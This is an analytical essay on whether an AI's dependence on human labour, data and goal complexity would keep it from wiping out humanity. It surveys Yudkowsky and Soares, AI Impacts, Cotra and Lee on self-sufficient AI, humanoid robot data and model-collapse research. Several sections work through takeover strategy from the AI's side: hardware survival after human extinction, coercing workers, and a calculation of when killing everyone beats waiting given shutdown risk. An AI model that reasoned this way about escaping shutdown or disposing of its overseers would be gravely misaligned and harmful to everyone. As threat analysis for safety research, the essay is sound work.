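They support this with the history of chickens. Hens are still the most efficient way we have to make eggs, but our dependence on them has not made their lives pleasant. Farmers bred them to lay faster and crammed them into cheap housing, and some chickens bred for meat now grow breasts so large that they can't walk. Conditions have improved in some places because some people care about chickens as well as eggs. The need for farm animals may not last either. Several companies are trying to make beef without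 cows, and if they succeed, there will be far fewer cows.

Yudkowsky had used the same reasoning against Schmidhuber at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI. He said an AI whose goal is to find simple explanations for what it observes could build devices that produce complicated data from a short "seed" and then reveal the seed. For example, a device could print a million random-looking binary digits, which the AI can't compress and has to store in full. The device then reveals a 256-digit seed from which a short program can regenerate the whole sequence. This saves the AI almost a million digits of storage, and it can repeat the process with another device.

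How damaging this is depends on what the AI is rewarded for. If it is rewarded for every saving in storage, it can earn reward from the devices forever. If it is rewarded only for improving its method of compression, the devices stop earning it reward once it has learned to look for a seed, and it then needs data with new kinds of pattern. People could supply some of this data, but so might other machines. Schmidhuber rejects a similar argument for keeping humans. He told The Hindu that *The Matrix*, in which machines live off the energy of human brains, has the "stupidest plot ever", because a brain produces about thirty watts and keeping the person alive takes much more. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same complaint about the film.

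Against xAI, they ask what an AI that wanted truth would be measuring. If every true statement counted, it could produce endless arithmetic. If it wanted the kinds of truth that people tend to express, it could find a more efficient way to get them than letting people live as they please. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* adds that nobody knows how to give an AI a robust desire for truth. Its example is xAI's chatbot, Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after the company told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims.

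### What the substitution reply assumes

The reply works well when people are only a cause of what the AI wants and the AI has almost unlimited technology. It is much weaker before the AI has that technology. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that synthetic meat is a hard engineering problem and that farmers still need hens. Similarly, an AI might be able to describe a better source of symmetry, jokes or scientific ideas long before it could build one. Until it can build one, it loses what it wants by killing people, even if a better substitute is physically possible.

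An AI would also have to gain enough from replacing people to justify the effort. People already exist, feed themselves, and make art without being asked. Suppose people write 100 songs a day, and an AI could use the same land and energy to make 10,000. If it wants as many songs as possible, it would lose 9,900 a day by keeping people. But it has no reason to replace them for music if it wants only 80, though it might still want the land for something else.

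The reply also tends to consider what would best satisfy each preference separately. But an AI with many preferences would try to get the best total. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares themselves imagine an AI that wants 200 different things and adds them up into a single score. Suppose that a specialised machine would earn this AI 10 points on one of the 200, while a human town on the same land would earn 1 point on each of 50. The town would give the AI a higher total, 50 points to 10, even though it isn't the best way to satisfy any single preference.

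This is probably the best argument that complexity protects people. It exposes a gap in the claim that happy, free humans would not be the best way to fulfil any of an AI's strange goals, because even if that is true of each goal separately, such humans could still be the best way to fulfil all the goals together.

Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that the AI would design something to serve all 50 preferences at once. A machine that earned 2 points on each would beat the town by 100 to 50. Nobody designed humans to satisfy an AI, so some other arrangement of matter would probably satisfy it better. But each added preference makes the machine harder to design, so a complex goal could keep people useful for longer, even if not forever.

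An AI might also stop needing new things. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* describes a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to work with. It spends its first million years and one galaxy trying every plausible recipe, then uses everything else to make the best one over and over. If it had kept human bakers for their ideas, it would stop needing them once it had tried the recipes. Yudkowsky argues in *In Praise of Boredom* that any agent has to balance exploring against using what it has found, but need not share the human desire for a steady supply of novelty. An AI could learn that desire from people, though, and then its need for new things might never end.

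Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that the book relies on vague theory, parables and analogies instead of evidence. Transformer's *Book Review* says that Yudkowsky and Soares do not compellingly explain why humans keep monkeys around when eliminating them might serve our aims better. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in their supplement that many people care about chimpanzees and try to protect them, but chimpanzees are endangered because other people want land and wood. This fits their view that only direct concern protects a weaker species, but it also shows that some concern, even from a minority, can keep a species going for a long time.

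Yudkowsky and Soares's most striking evidence is an experiment on beetles. In the late 1970s the biologist Michael Wade and his colleagues bred beetles under conditions that favoured groups with slow population growth. Some beetles became worse at laying eggs, some took longer to grow up, and some became cannibals that especially favoured larvae. They did not evolve to eat less. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that we shouldn't expect a non-human process to arrive at solutions we would like. That is a fair warning about goals that specify only a result. But human writing had no influence on natural selection, and an AI with human-derived goals might also care how it got the result.

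### The fragility of value

Yudkowsky's fragility argument is about an AI whose human-derived goals are almost right. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he argued that human values have several dimensions, and that losing just one could make the future worthless. The LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* page compares this to dialling a phone number with nine of its ten digits correct, which does not connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend.

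Yudkowsky gives three main examples. A mind with every human value except a dislike of boredom might replay one perfect experience forever. A mind that valued human feelings, but not what the feelings were about, might enjoy the sense of having made a great discovery without discovering anything. And a mind that didn't value conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though he isn't sure this last case is possible.

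A small omission from an AI's goals can do a lot of damage. Suppose a good human life spends 100 units of resources equally on ten things, and an AI has learned to value only nine of them. The AI sees no value in the ten units spent on the tenth, so it moves them to the other nine, which now get about 11 each. By its own standards, it has made life 11% better. But it has also removed the person if the tenth thing was that somebody should be alive to experience the other nine.

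If the missing value was novelty, however, people might survive, though their future would be a terrible waste. The wiki describes such a future as full of individuals who replay a single optimal experience. Fragility is a claim about how good the future would be by human standards, and it predicts extinction only if the AI's mistake concerns the need for living people.

The argument also assumes that the AI optimises very hard and has an enormous range of options. An assistant with a slightly mistaken idea of helpfulness will usually behave much like one with the right idea, because in an ordinary office the same few actions score well on both. Their behaviour differs when they can redesign the office and everyone in it. Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect an AI's goals to be this nearly right anyway. They write in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that engineers who could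 give a superintelligence every human value except novelty would almost surely be able to stop it before they had finished the job.

If human values are as fragile as Yudkowsky thinks, their fragility could even help the reply from dependence. The arithmetic with 100 components assumed that an AI could make up for losing one by doing better on the rest. With fragile values it can't, since no amount of pleasure makes up for having nobody there to feel it. An AI that inherited this structure, and counted living people among the things it couldn't do without, would not kill them for a gain of just over 1%, or for any gain at all. But this requires the AI to have learned correctly that living people are indispensable.

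### Goals about particular people

Many human goals also refer to particular people. A father who wants his daughter to be happy would not accept a happier girl in her place. If an AI learned to care about existing people in this way, the substitution reply would not apply, because no substitute would satisfy its goal.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that such a goal is possible. In a footnote to the same page, they discuss an AI whose goal "points at" humanity in particular and at whatever humans are trying to do, so that nobody would need to list every human value and weight it correctly. They think humanity could one day build such an AI, but not with today's methods, which grow an AI's motives through training instead of designing them. They and the optimists can agree that an AI with this goal would want to keep us, so their disagreement here is mostly about what training produces.

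An AI that cared about particular people might still edit them to suit its other preferences, as Yudkowsky and Soares suspect, much as people who love nature might remove the parasites from it. It might also count a digital copy as the same person. If it cared only about people alive today, it could look after each of them perfectly while preventing any more births, and no humans would be left in little more than a century.

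## Industrial evidence on how far AI depends on human work

Direct dependence is the easiest form of the reply to check against facts, because it has more to do with industry than with an AI's goals. AI currently depends on humans almost entirely. People disagree about how long an AI could keep running without us and how soon it could stop needing us.

### What people do for the machines

Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth suddenly dying. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, replied in the essay *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly) that both sides can lose a conflict. In a world like ours, an AI that killed everyone would also kill the people who keep it running.

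Data centres take their power from a grid that people operate. The chips turn that power into heat, so pumps and fans have to run whenever the chips do. All of this equipment breaks, and somebody has to make and fit the replacements. AI Impacts estimates that a GPU, the type of chip that does most of the computing for AI, lasts about five to seven years. Only a few companies, scattered across the world, can carry out each step in making a new one. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) traces the supply chain back to the specialised mines that produce very pure quartz. Manufacturers turn the quartz into silicon wafers, and lithography machines use light to print circuits on the wafers to make chips.

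Skill may be harder to replace than parts. AI Impacts points out that much of what chip-makers know is in the heads of their engineers, who pass it on through apprenticeship, and that other organisations have struggled to copy it. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity could need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that a clever enough AI could rediscover the rest by trial and error. But an AI that killed the engineers before it had learned what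 they know would have to experiment while its hardware was wearing out.

Mark Neyer, who had worked on data centre reliability at Google, objected in *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"* (2022) that the agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model can't break down. He argued that a real agent might be very gentle with everything around it to avoid accidentally destroying itself, and that it would have trouble finding better repairers than people. People run on about 90 watts, heal themselves, and can use the same body to unplug a fibre-optic cable or debug a neural network. Neyer had found that getting a robot to reseat optical cables reliably was "really, really hard".

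A commenter, Donald Hobson, answered that people are less efficient than they look, since they live on plants, which capture sunlight about a tenth as efficiently as solar panels. He added that it wouldn't matter if robots took ten times as long as people to do every job, provided they were reliable and could build more robots. The second point is stronger. Neyer is comparing costs, but an AI that saw people as a threat might accept much higher costs for a repair crew that couldn't turn against it.

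### How long the hardware would last

Suppose that everyone dies, the power somehow stays on, and 15% of the AI's hardware fails each year with nobody to replace it. After one year 85% remains, and after two years 72%. After ten years the share is

0.85^10 = 0.197

or about 20%. The 15% is an assumption and not a measured failure rate, but it roughly matches the lifetime that AI Impacts gives, because it implies that a chip lasts 1/0.15, or about 6.7 years, on average. It may be too high if part of that lifetime reflects operators throwing out working chips to make room for better ones. An AI with no new chips on the way would keep the old ones until they failed.

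An AI could also make its existing hardware last. A commenter on Neyer's follow-up, *You are Underestimating The Likelihood*, replied that an AI that needed to survive a decade without maintenance could keep much of its equipment switched off in reserve. It could also store more than the usual three copies of its data. Silicon chips, the hardest parts to make, are less likely to fail than fans, spinning disks and capacitors.

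An AI could last much longer by keeping spare hardware in reserve. If it needs only a tenth of its machines, and machines age only when they are on, then losing 15% of the running machines each year uses up 1.5% of the original stock. The other 90% would last 60 years as spares. If the AI ran everything from the first day, it would fall below the tenth it needs after a little over 14 years. Sixty years is too high an estimate, because idle machines age too and something has to plug in the spares. Still, chip failures alone probably wouldn't bring down a careful AI within a decade.

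Power and cooling are a bigger problem than chip failures, because a data centre can lose one chip in a thousand with little effect but stops if it loses its only power line. If twenty systems all have to work, and each has a 95% chance of lasting a year without repairs, the chance that all twenty do is 0.95^20, or about 36%. An AI spread over hundreds of sites could keep running after losing many of them, though sites on the same grid might fail together.

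An AI could therefore kill everyone before it has a complete robot industry and still keep running, if it learns to repair and replace its equipment before too much of it fails. How much time it has depends on how well it prepared.

### Rehearsals, robots and coerced workers

AI Impacts thinks an AI would find it hard to hide preparations to do without human workers. It could be confident of running its whole supply chain only if it had tested that it could. Without such tests, it would be risking its future on skills it had never used. Robots with hands as good as ours would help, but they wouldn't remove that risk, because most people have such hands and still can't make a computer chip. AI Impacts expects that an AI manufacturing semiconductors or maintaining its own grid would be much easier to notice than one lying about its goals.

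An AI's need to rehearse doing without human workers is not very reassuring, because it would not have to rehearse in secret. Companies want AI to run factories and are paying for the research, so an AI could practise on one factory after another with the owners' approval. AI Impacts considers the possibility that people will ask an AI to show that it can recreate itself, for instance by designing self-replicating space probes, and calls this an obviously dangerous request. A request to cut staffing at a wafer plant would sound ordinary, and the AI might learn more from it.

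Commenters on the essay suggested other ways an AI could stop depending on people. It might find a much simpler way to manufacture its hardware, or it might have enough automated industry to give it years to learn the remaining repairs. One commenter argued that an AI able to kill everyone in an instant would be competent enough to have secured its independence first. That seems likely for an AI that plans well, but the same commenter admitted that today's systems fail in very inhuman ways. Another described an AI that play-acts as a villain, seizes much of the world's computing and power, and later needs maintenance when nobody is there to provide it.

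An AI could also keep the workers but take away their freedom. AI Impacts replies that it would have to persuade or enslave everyone with the relevant skills, a larger and more widely spread group than the few people it would need for a smaller plot. Neyer thought enslavement would require a single world government, because people in any country that remained free would attack the hardware elsewhere. Both obstacles make coercion harder for an AI that wants to take control quickly. They matter less for an AI that pays people, since few employees ask what their work is ultimately for.

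### Sudden killing and gradual replacement

The AI researcher Richard Ngo made the most important objection in a comment on Neyer's first essay. He accepted it as a good argument against "suddenly killing humans", but not against "gradually automating away all humans". Human labour is cheap now, he wrote, but it won't always be the cheapest option, so automation will happen by default. Automation also leaves people with less power over the future, which suits an AI whose goals conflict with theirs. He also noted that rulers who needed cheap labour had often enslaved people instead of treating them gently.

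Neyer largely agreed that gradual replacement was possible and asked what it would look like. In his second essay he suggested that an AI might spend a century augmenting human biology until we became human-machine hybrids, which he thought would be a great outcome. He also argued that the chance of AI causing extinction, or drastically curtailing humanity's future, was closer to 5% than to the 15% given by the organisers of an essay prize. A commenter asked why the AI would replace us with better versions of ourselves and not with robots that have no feelings and simply obey it. The argument from dependence gives the AI no reason to prefer better humans, since a robot that replaces a technician only has to do the technician's job.

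Neyer proposed a useful warning sign, a sealed data centre whose machines repair everything inside it, so that it needs nothing from outside except discarded electronics. If one appeared, we would know that an AI could soon do without us. In the second essay he also proposed counting how often data centres, long-distance optical networks and power stations need a person to step in. This count is the better measure because it would fall gradually and give people time to react. A sealed data centre would come very late, perhaps long after an AI could manage with a few thousand obedient workers.

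### Self-sufficient AI in ten years or fifty

This process ends in self-sufficient AI, a milestone that Cotra proposed in January 2026. Her definition requires the AI population to be able to go on making copies of itself indefinitely, not just keep existing systems running. The machines would have to replace their own parts, mine new materials, build new power stations and find substitutes for resources that ran short. They might also have to protect themselves against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

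The milestone depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. An AI could have every skill it needed and still fall short because companies still had people running the power stations. Cotra thinks AI companies and chip-makers would race to automate their operations, and doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years once AI had the skills.

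She thinks self-sufficient AI might arrive within five years and is more likely than not to arrive within ten. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

Much of Lee's scepticism comes from reporting on simpler robots. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where sidewalk robots, boxes on wheels that travel at four miles an hour, were delivering lunch. They worked well, and he expected to see them everywhere soon. The company behind them has since grown a lot, but its robots still aren't everywhere, even though he thinks it needed no major breakthrough. He learned a similar lesson from self-driving cars. Ten years ago Waymo's software was handling 99% of cases correctly, and it proved very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%.

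He thinks humanoid robots' hands lack the touch and fine control of human hands, and that the robots use too much energy and break too often. Even after somebody builds a prototype with all the necessary abilities, he would expect it to take ten to twenty years to produce the 100 million or billion affordable, repairable robots that could replace human labour.

Cotra thinks poor software limits robots more than poor hardware does. If she is right, better AI could make robots more useful without changes to their hardware, including those already in warehouses. She also thinks a superintelligent AI might do without humanoid robots by directing laboratory work and inventing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that a smart enough AI would probably find a way, but thinks it could take decades. This is probably their deepest disagreement, and robot shipment figures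 can't resolve it.

Cotra and Lee also disagree about how many people an AI would need during the transition. Cotra imagines AI directing unskilled workers through cameras and earpieces. She guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, but thinks a highly automated economy could plausibly need only thousands. Lee thinks thousands is far too low, because even if robots did 99% of each job, people would have to be nearby for the last 1%. Someone would have to be at the mine in Chile, and someone else would have to climb the telephone pole or crawl under the floor to connect a cable.

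Lee's point also implies that, if the industry keeps growing, machines could do a rising share of the work for years without any fall in the number of people an AI relies on. Suppose that AI needs 30 million people today. If machines take over 99% of the work, the number falls to 300,000, but if the industry then grows a hundredfold, it rises to 30 million again. An AI could, however, choose to shrink the industry to a hundredth of that size, and would then need only 300,000 people.

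Cotra says that once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, a takeover could succeed with a small group of coerced people or willing defectors. The AI's dependence on human labour would then not protect most of humanity.

### What the robots of 2026 can do

Cotra and Lee both said what would change their minds. Cotra would watch how fast robot hands improve and how many humanoid robots factories produce. She also wants a map of the whole AI supply chain that shows which tasks people still do, and would expect machines to take over more of them in the next few years. If general-purpose robotics stagnated, she would push her forecast back. Lee would look at the number of humanoids, their abilities, and especially their cost and how easy they are to repair. He treats humanoids as the best indicator because a specialised robot usually needs a person beside it to carry parts or fix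 faults. He said a rapid rise in their number would be a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots were "not amazing".

Shipments of humanoid robots are rising rapidly. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives about 19,100 for the first half of 2026, against about 5,100 a year earlier. In December, DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reported a higher count from the market research firm Counterpoint, which found that shipments had passed 38,000 in nine months, with more than 16,000 in the third quarter.

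By Lee's own test this counts against him, but the way buyers use the robots weakens the evidence. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* attributes more than 60% of shipments in the first half of the year to entertainment, performance, research and the production of training data. About 19% went to service and guidance, which leaves at most about a fifth for factories, warehouses and everything else. TechNode reports that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70%, so the two counts evidently classify the robots differently, and "commercial" could include robots that greet shoppers. Robots used for entertainment do nothing to keep a power station running, although making them teaches manufacturers how to build later ones more cheaply.

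Humanoid robots are still unreliable outside controlled settings. *Automation exception logs (robotics)* (Neely, 2026) describes a November experiment in which the Chinese company AgiBot put six humanoids on a 24-hour shift in a Shanghai convenience store. Together they handled 1,730 distinct tasks, and four finished the shift. Of the other two, one couldn't stock the shelves, and the other walked out of the store after it couldn't get around a full rubbish bin. In the same week, two of Xiaomi's humanoids sorted parts in a factory for eight hours with no reported malfunctions, but the company wouldn't say how many parts they sorted.

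*Four Key Roadblocks for Humanoid Robot Deployment in 2026* (Blake, 2026), a short trade article, adds that humanoids run for two to four hours on a charge, while industrial shifts last eight to twelve, and that their hands still regularly fail to grasp things. Short battery life makes robot labour more expensive but not impossible, since several robots can take turns. Unreliable grasping is a more serious problem for an AI that wants to survive alone, because repair work often involves objects in unexpected places.

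Robots have also begun to do the repair work that Neyer had in mind. *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in August that Meta was testing robots that swap cables and restart servers. According to Techstrong IT, the robots can also reseat hardware and inspect equipment, but they need human supervision and are still limited by their speed, their battery life and the clutter of a real data centre. Microsoft researchers have built a system in which one robot arm moves cables aside and a second inserts a transceiver, the plug-in part that connects a machine to an optical cable. The system has completed the whole job in physical experiments. This is close to the task Neyer found so hard in 2022, but it is still far from doing the job every night for years without supervision.

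Chip factories are harder to judge. Lee suspects that they have already automated most routine work and that the remaining workers are there to fix machines when they break, which takes specific knowledge and a willingness to work nights. If so, the remaining jobs are the hardest to automate. Cotra expects strong pressure to automate them anyway, because TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, is not expanding fast enough to meet the demand she foresees. She suggested that someone study how physically automated TSMC is now.

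### How fast robots could multiply

TechNode reports a projection of 60,000 humanoids for all of 2026. If production then doubled every year, the total ever made would pass 100 million, the lower end of Lee's range, during 2036, about when Cotra's ten years end. But the same projection puts annual shipments at 500,000 in 2030, which implies growth of about 70% a year. At that rate, the total would pass 100 million in 2039. Fortune (2026) cites a more optimistic forecast from the research firm Omdia that annual shipments could pass a million by the early 2030s.

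These dates fit Cotra's forecast better than Lee's, but they hold only if a trend just a few years old continues for another decade. They are also based on every robot ever made, including any that has worn out. Lee refuses to extrapolate mainly because robots need repair. If a robot's elbow motor fails after a week, doubling production mostly doubles the number of broken robots.

Growth could speed up once robots build robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, sets out three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers and makes them more productive. Better individual work might double output, better organisation might triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs might double it again, for a total gain of about tenfold. In the second stage, robots do all the physical work, including making more robots. In the third, microscopic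 machines replace the robots and could double in number within days or weeks.

Forethought estimates that robots would at first take about a year to double in number, compared with six years for the most recent doubling of the world's robots. One way it reaches this estimate is by comparing factories' output with their physical capital. American manufacturers produced $2.6 of value in 2022 for every $5.4 of physical capital, so if all of their output were new factories and machines, they would double their capital in about two years. Better management by AI might cut that to a year or less.

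The estimate assumes that AI can control today's robot hardware as well as people control their own bodies. Lee wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years, but he doesn't think the hardware is good enough. We can therefore learn little from the estimate about when people will cease to be necessary, but a lot about how quickly things could change afterwards. Going from a million capable robots to 100 million takes between six and seven doublings, or under seven years at one doubling a year. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, which Forethought takes to be typical of the economy as a whole, it would take less than five years.

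The first stage deserves as much attention as the later ones because people are still indispensable in it but no longer make the decisions. Cotra likewise thinks AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control of it while relying on humans for physical tasks.

### When an AI could afford to kill people

Human labour would still have some value when AI first becomes self-sufficient. In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divides the automation of an industry into three milestones. At "adequacy", machines can first produce some output, however little, without human help. At "parity", the industry would produce less after losing its AI than after losing its people. At "supremacy", it would produce more without people, just as a human partner no longer improves a chess computer's play. The invented figures below illustrate these milestones for the production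 of AI itself, with output set at 100 when humans and AI work together.

| Stage | Output without humans | Output without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 70 |
| Adequacy | 5 | 50 |
| Parity | 35 | 30 |
| Supremacy | 105 | 5 |

An AI that killed everyone at adequacy would survive but lose 95% of its production, so D would still be large in the elimination inequality. How much this would deter the AI depends on how quickly it could recover. Output would have to double a little more than four times to return to its earlier level. That would take just over four years if the number of robots doubled every year, but about 26 years if each doubling took six years, as the most recent one did. An AI with plans for the next million years might regard either delay as minor.

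An AI might kill everyone even before it could adequately replace human work. AI Impacts calls it an unacceptable risk for an AI to do so before it knows that it can look after itself, but waiting has risks too. Suppose that an AI would have a 20% chance of surviving if it killed everyone now, and would be sure to survive if it lasted ten years and killed everyone then. If there is a 5% chance each year that people shut it down or a rival AI overtakes it, it has a 60% chance of lasting the ten years, so it should wait. If the yearly risk is 20%, its chance of lasting that long is only 11%, so it is more likely to survive by killing everyone now. Dependence on humans therefore restrains an AI less when people are about to switch it off or are racing to build its successor.

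An AI that can wait could instead let people finish replacing their own labour with machines. They have commercial reasons to do so, as farmers did when they replaced horses with tractors. The AI would not have to risk its supply of power or chips during the process. Once the process was complete, D would no longer include any human labour, and the AI's reasons for keeping people alive would have to come from elsewhere, such as their value as a backup or the goals it had learned.

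## Training experiments on whether AI needs new human information

An AI that killed everyone might lose whatever it could still have learned from them, even if machines had already taken over all the physical work. This is the informational version of the argument from indirect need. Training experiments are directly relevant to it because developers already train some models on new human data and others without it.

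### Humanity as a source of data

The forum essay *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* treats learning as compression. A neural network that learns from text stores the patterns in it rather than every word, so ChatGPT is in effect a compressed internet. The argument then runs as follows:

1. An agent with a better-compressed picture of the world has more accurate beliefs, which help it achieve almost any goal.
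2. An agent can't improve this picture by running simulations, because it can simulate only what it has already compressed. Playing chess against itself is "sterile" in this sense.
3. It therefore needs patterns from outside itself. Stars and empty space offer few, and human civilisation is part of the largest known deposit.
4. By killing people, it would destroy patterns that it might one day need.

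Schmidhuber's curious AI compresses data for its own sake. In this argument, compression is only an instrumental goal, so the argument should apply to a paperclip maximiser as much as to an AI with human-derived goals.

According to the essay, an AI would let people live and also avoid interfering with them, because interference would spoil the patterns. It might move into space and observe the Earth from there. The essay compares this to how humans protect the Nicobar islanders from outside contact and sterilise probes before sending them to Mars. But in this argument the AI's survival comes first, so the conclusion holds only if people pose no threat. People left alone might build a rival AI, and the first AI could not prevent this without interfering.

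A commenter asked how likely it was that a society of happy humans would be the best possible arrangement of molecules for producing novelty. The commenter suggested that an AI might get more from people "toiling in the creativity salt mines", a genetically engineered species, or a machine designed to behave chaotically. This is a version of the substitution reply from the section on conceptual arguments. The author answered that interference contaminates the data, much as training a language model on text from language models does.

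The answer has some force against breeding people to order, because their behaviour would partly reflect the AI's own choices. But captive people could still surprise the AI, and an AI that wanted humans it hadn't influenced could isolate a small group, as the Nicobar example suggests. The author also expected text from GPT-4 to bias GPT-5. If that kind of contamination matters, an archive from before chatbots would be a cleaner source than anything written now by people who use chatbots every day.

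### Models trained on their own output

The comparison with language models refers to a real problem called model collapse, in which models deteriorate as each generation is trained on the output of earlier ones. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024), published in *Nature*, made the problem widely known.

When each model learns from the previous model's output, rare things disappear first. Suppose a word makes up one in every thousand words of human text, and each model writes a thousand words for the next one to learn from. The chance that the word doesn't appear in them is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If it doesn't appear, the next model never learns it and can't pass it on. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) reports that in theory, without any human data, a language model's output eventually shrinks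 to a single outcome. It also describes two other sources of error: models too simple to represent the data, and training that fails to find the best fit.

So far this supports the second step of the argument, since a model trained only on its own output learns nothing new and forgets much of what it knew. Keeping some of the original data changes the result. If human text makes up a tenth of every training set, the rare word makes up at least one in 10,000 words on average, so a later model can relearn it after an earlier one has lost it. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is unavoidable in a simple statistical model when synthetic data completely replace real data, but finds that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome.

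In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection as large as the original. The researchers either replaced the previous data with this collection or added it to everything they already had. Models got steadily worse when the data was replaced, but did as well as the first model or better when it accumulated.

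The researchers also tested whether accumulation helps only because it provides more data. They let the replacement collection grow just as fast but kept it entirely synthetic. Performance still declined, though more slowly.

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) explains these results by modelling repeated training as a random walk, in which each generation moves the model a little way in a random direction. With replacement, the steps stay the same size, so the expected squared error grows in proportion to the number of generations. With accumulation, each new batch is a smaller share of the total, and generation i adds at most 1/i² as much error as the first. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.65, the total error stays bounded. If the synthetic collection grows but the original data disappears, generation i adds 1/i as much error as the first, and the total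 grows without limit. The table applies these weights in the simplest case, counting the first model's error as 1.

| Generations | Replace the data | Replace with a growing synthetic collection | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | at most 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | at most 1.6 |

Accumulation doesn't always work this well. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with a model that generates images of faces, errors still rose slowly, and the faces lost details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on an accumulated mixture can end up worse than one trained on the real data alone. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes theoretical work in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data stops a model from improving as its training set grows. These findings are compatible with the table, which shows whether errors grow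 without limit, not whether synthetic data help. An AI that had kept track of which texts it wrote could also exclude them from its training data.

A closed loop, in which each generation of models learns from the previous generation's output, may not degrade. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* presents a mathematical model in which generations of learners settle on a stable, structured set of data. But remaining stable is not the same as improving, and real language models are much more complicated than deep linear networks.

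None of this gives an AI a reason to keep people alive. In all of Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments, the data that held off collapse were old files. The children's stories weren't written by humans, but by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Those systems had learned from people, so the experiment doesn't show that an AI could have started without us, but it does show that a fixed archive can replace fresh human text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book on AI systems that act on their own, gives the usual advice to anchor training in real human data. An AI can do that with a copy of the internet, even if no one who wrote it is still alive.

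### Learning from a checker

An archive can stop a model from getting worse, but an AI would need another source of improvement to surpass its archive. One such source is self-play, in which a system plays a game against itself and adjusts its play according to who wins. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess this way, using the rules but no human games, and beat Stockfish, one of the best chess programs of the time.

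Self-play avoids collapse because the rules of the game determine who won, and the system learns to favour the moves that led to wins instead of simply copying its own output. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) extends this to any problem whose answers a computer can check, for example by running code against tests or checking each step of a proof.

A model that gets a hard type of problem right 1% of the time has a 99% chance of at least one correct answer in 500 attempts at one problem. A model trained on all 500 attempts would still be wrong 99% of the time. But if a checker discards the wrong attempts, the next model learns only from correct answers and may get the next problem right 2% of the time. Nobody has to supply a solution, but the first model must sometimes succeed by itself, or there will be no correct answers to learn from.

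The claim that simulation teaches an agent little is therefore wrong for a large class of problems. The essay grants that simulation lets an agent discover the implications of what it knows, but treats this as a minor benefit. For any agent with limited time to think, working out those implications can be most of the task. The rules of chess, for example, determine in principle which opening is best, but a player who knows the rules may still play terribly. Simulation still can't reveal facts that don't follow from what an agent already knows, so an AI can't learn the population of Lagos by playing chess.

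Self-improvement also needs a reliable check. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* reports that models revising their own text usually stop improving within a few rounds and often fail to correct an error even when somebody shows them where it is. If nothing else checks a model's work, the model can reinforce its own mistakes. Humans can provide an outside check, but so can a game's rules, a proof checker or a laboratory instrument.

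### The Riemann hypothesis

The most impressive recent achievement on a checkable problem is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where the zeta function equals zero. The locations of these zeros determine how regularly prime numbers occur. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, after several independent checking programs had accepted it, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct.

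The proof drew heavily on what people had already written. It builds on Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean. Alpöge describes the argument as descended from one that the mathematician Stepanov used for a related problem. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) lists the published results that the proof uses. All of these sources would still exist if their authors were dead, so they count as stored records.

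Alpöge himself made a different kind of contribution. In a letter quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he explains that he had Claude work with him to combine two quite different ideas in a simplified setting, then guided the work to the corresponding situation for the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". For example, Claude proposed how long a chain of certain transformations had to be, which Alpöge thought would astonish fellow mathematicians.

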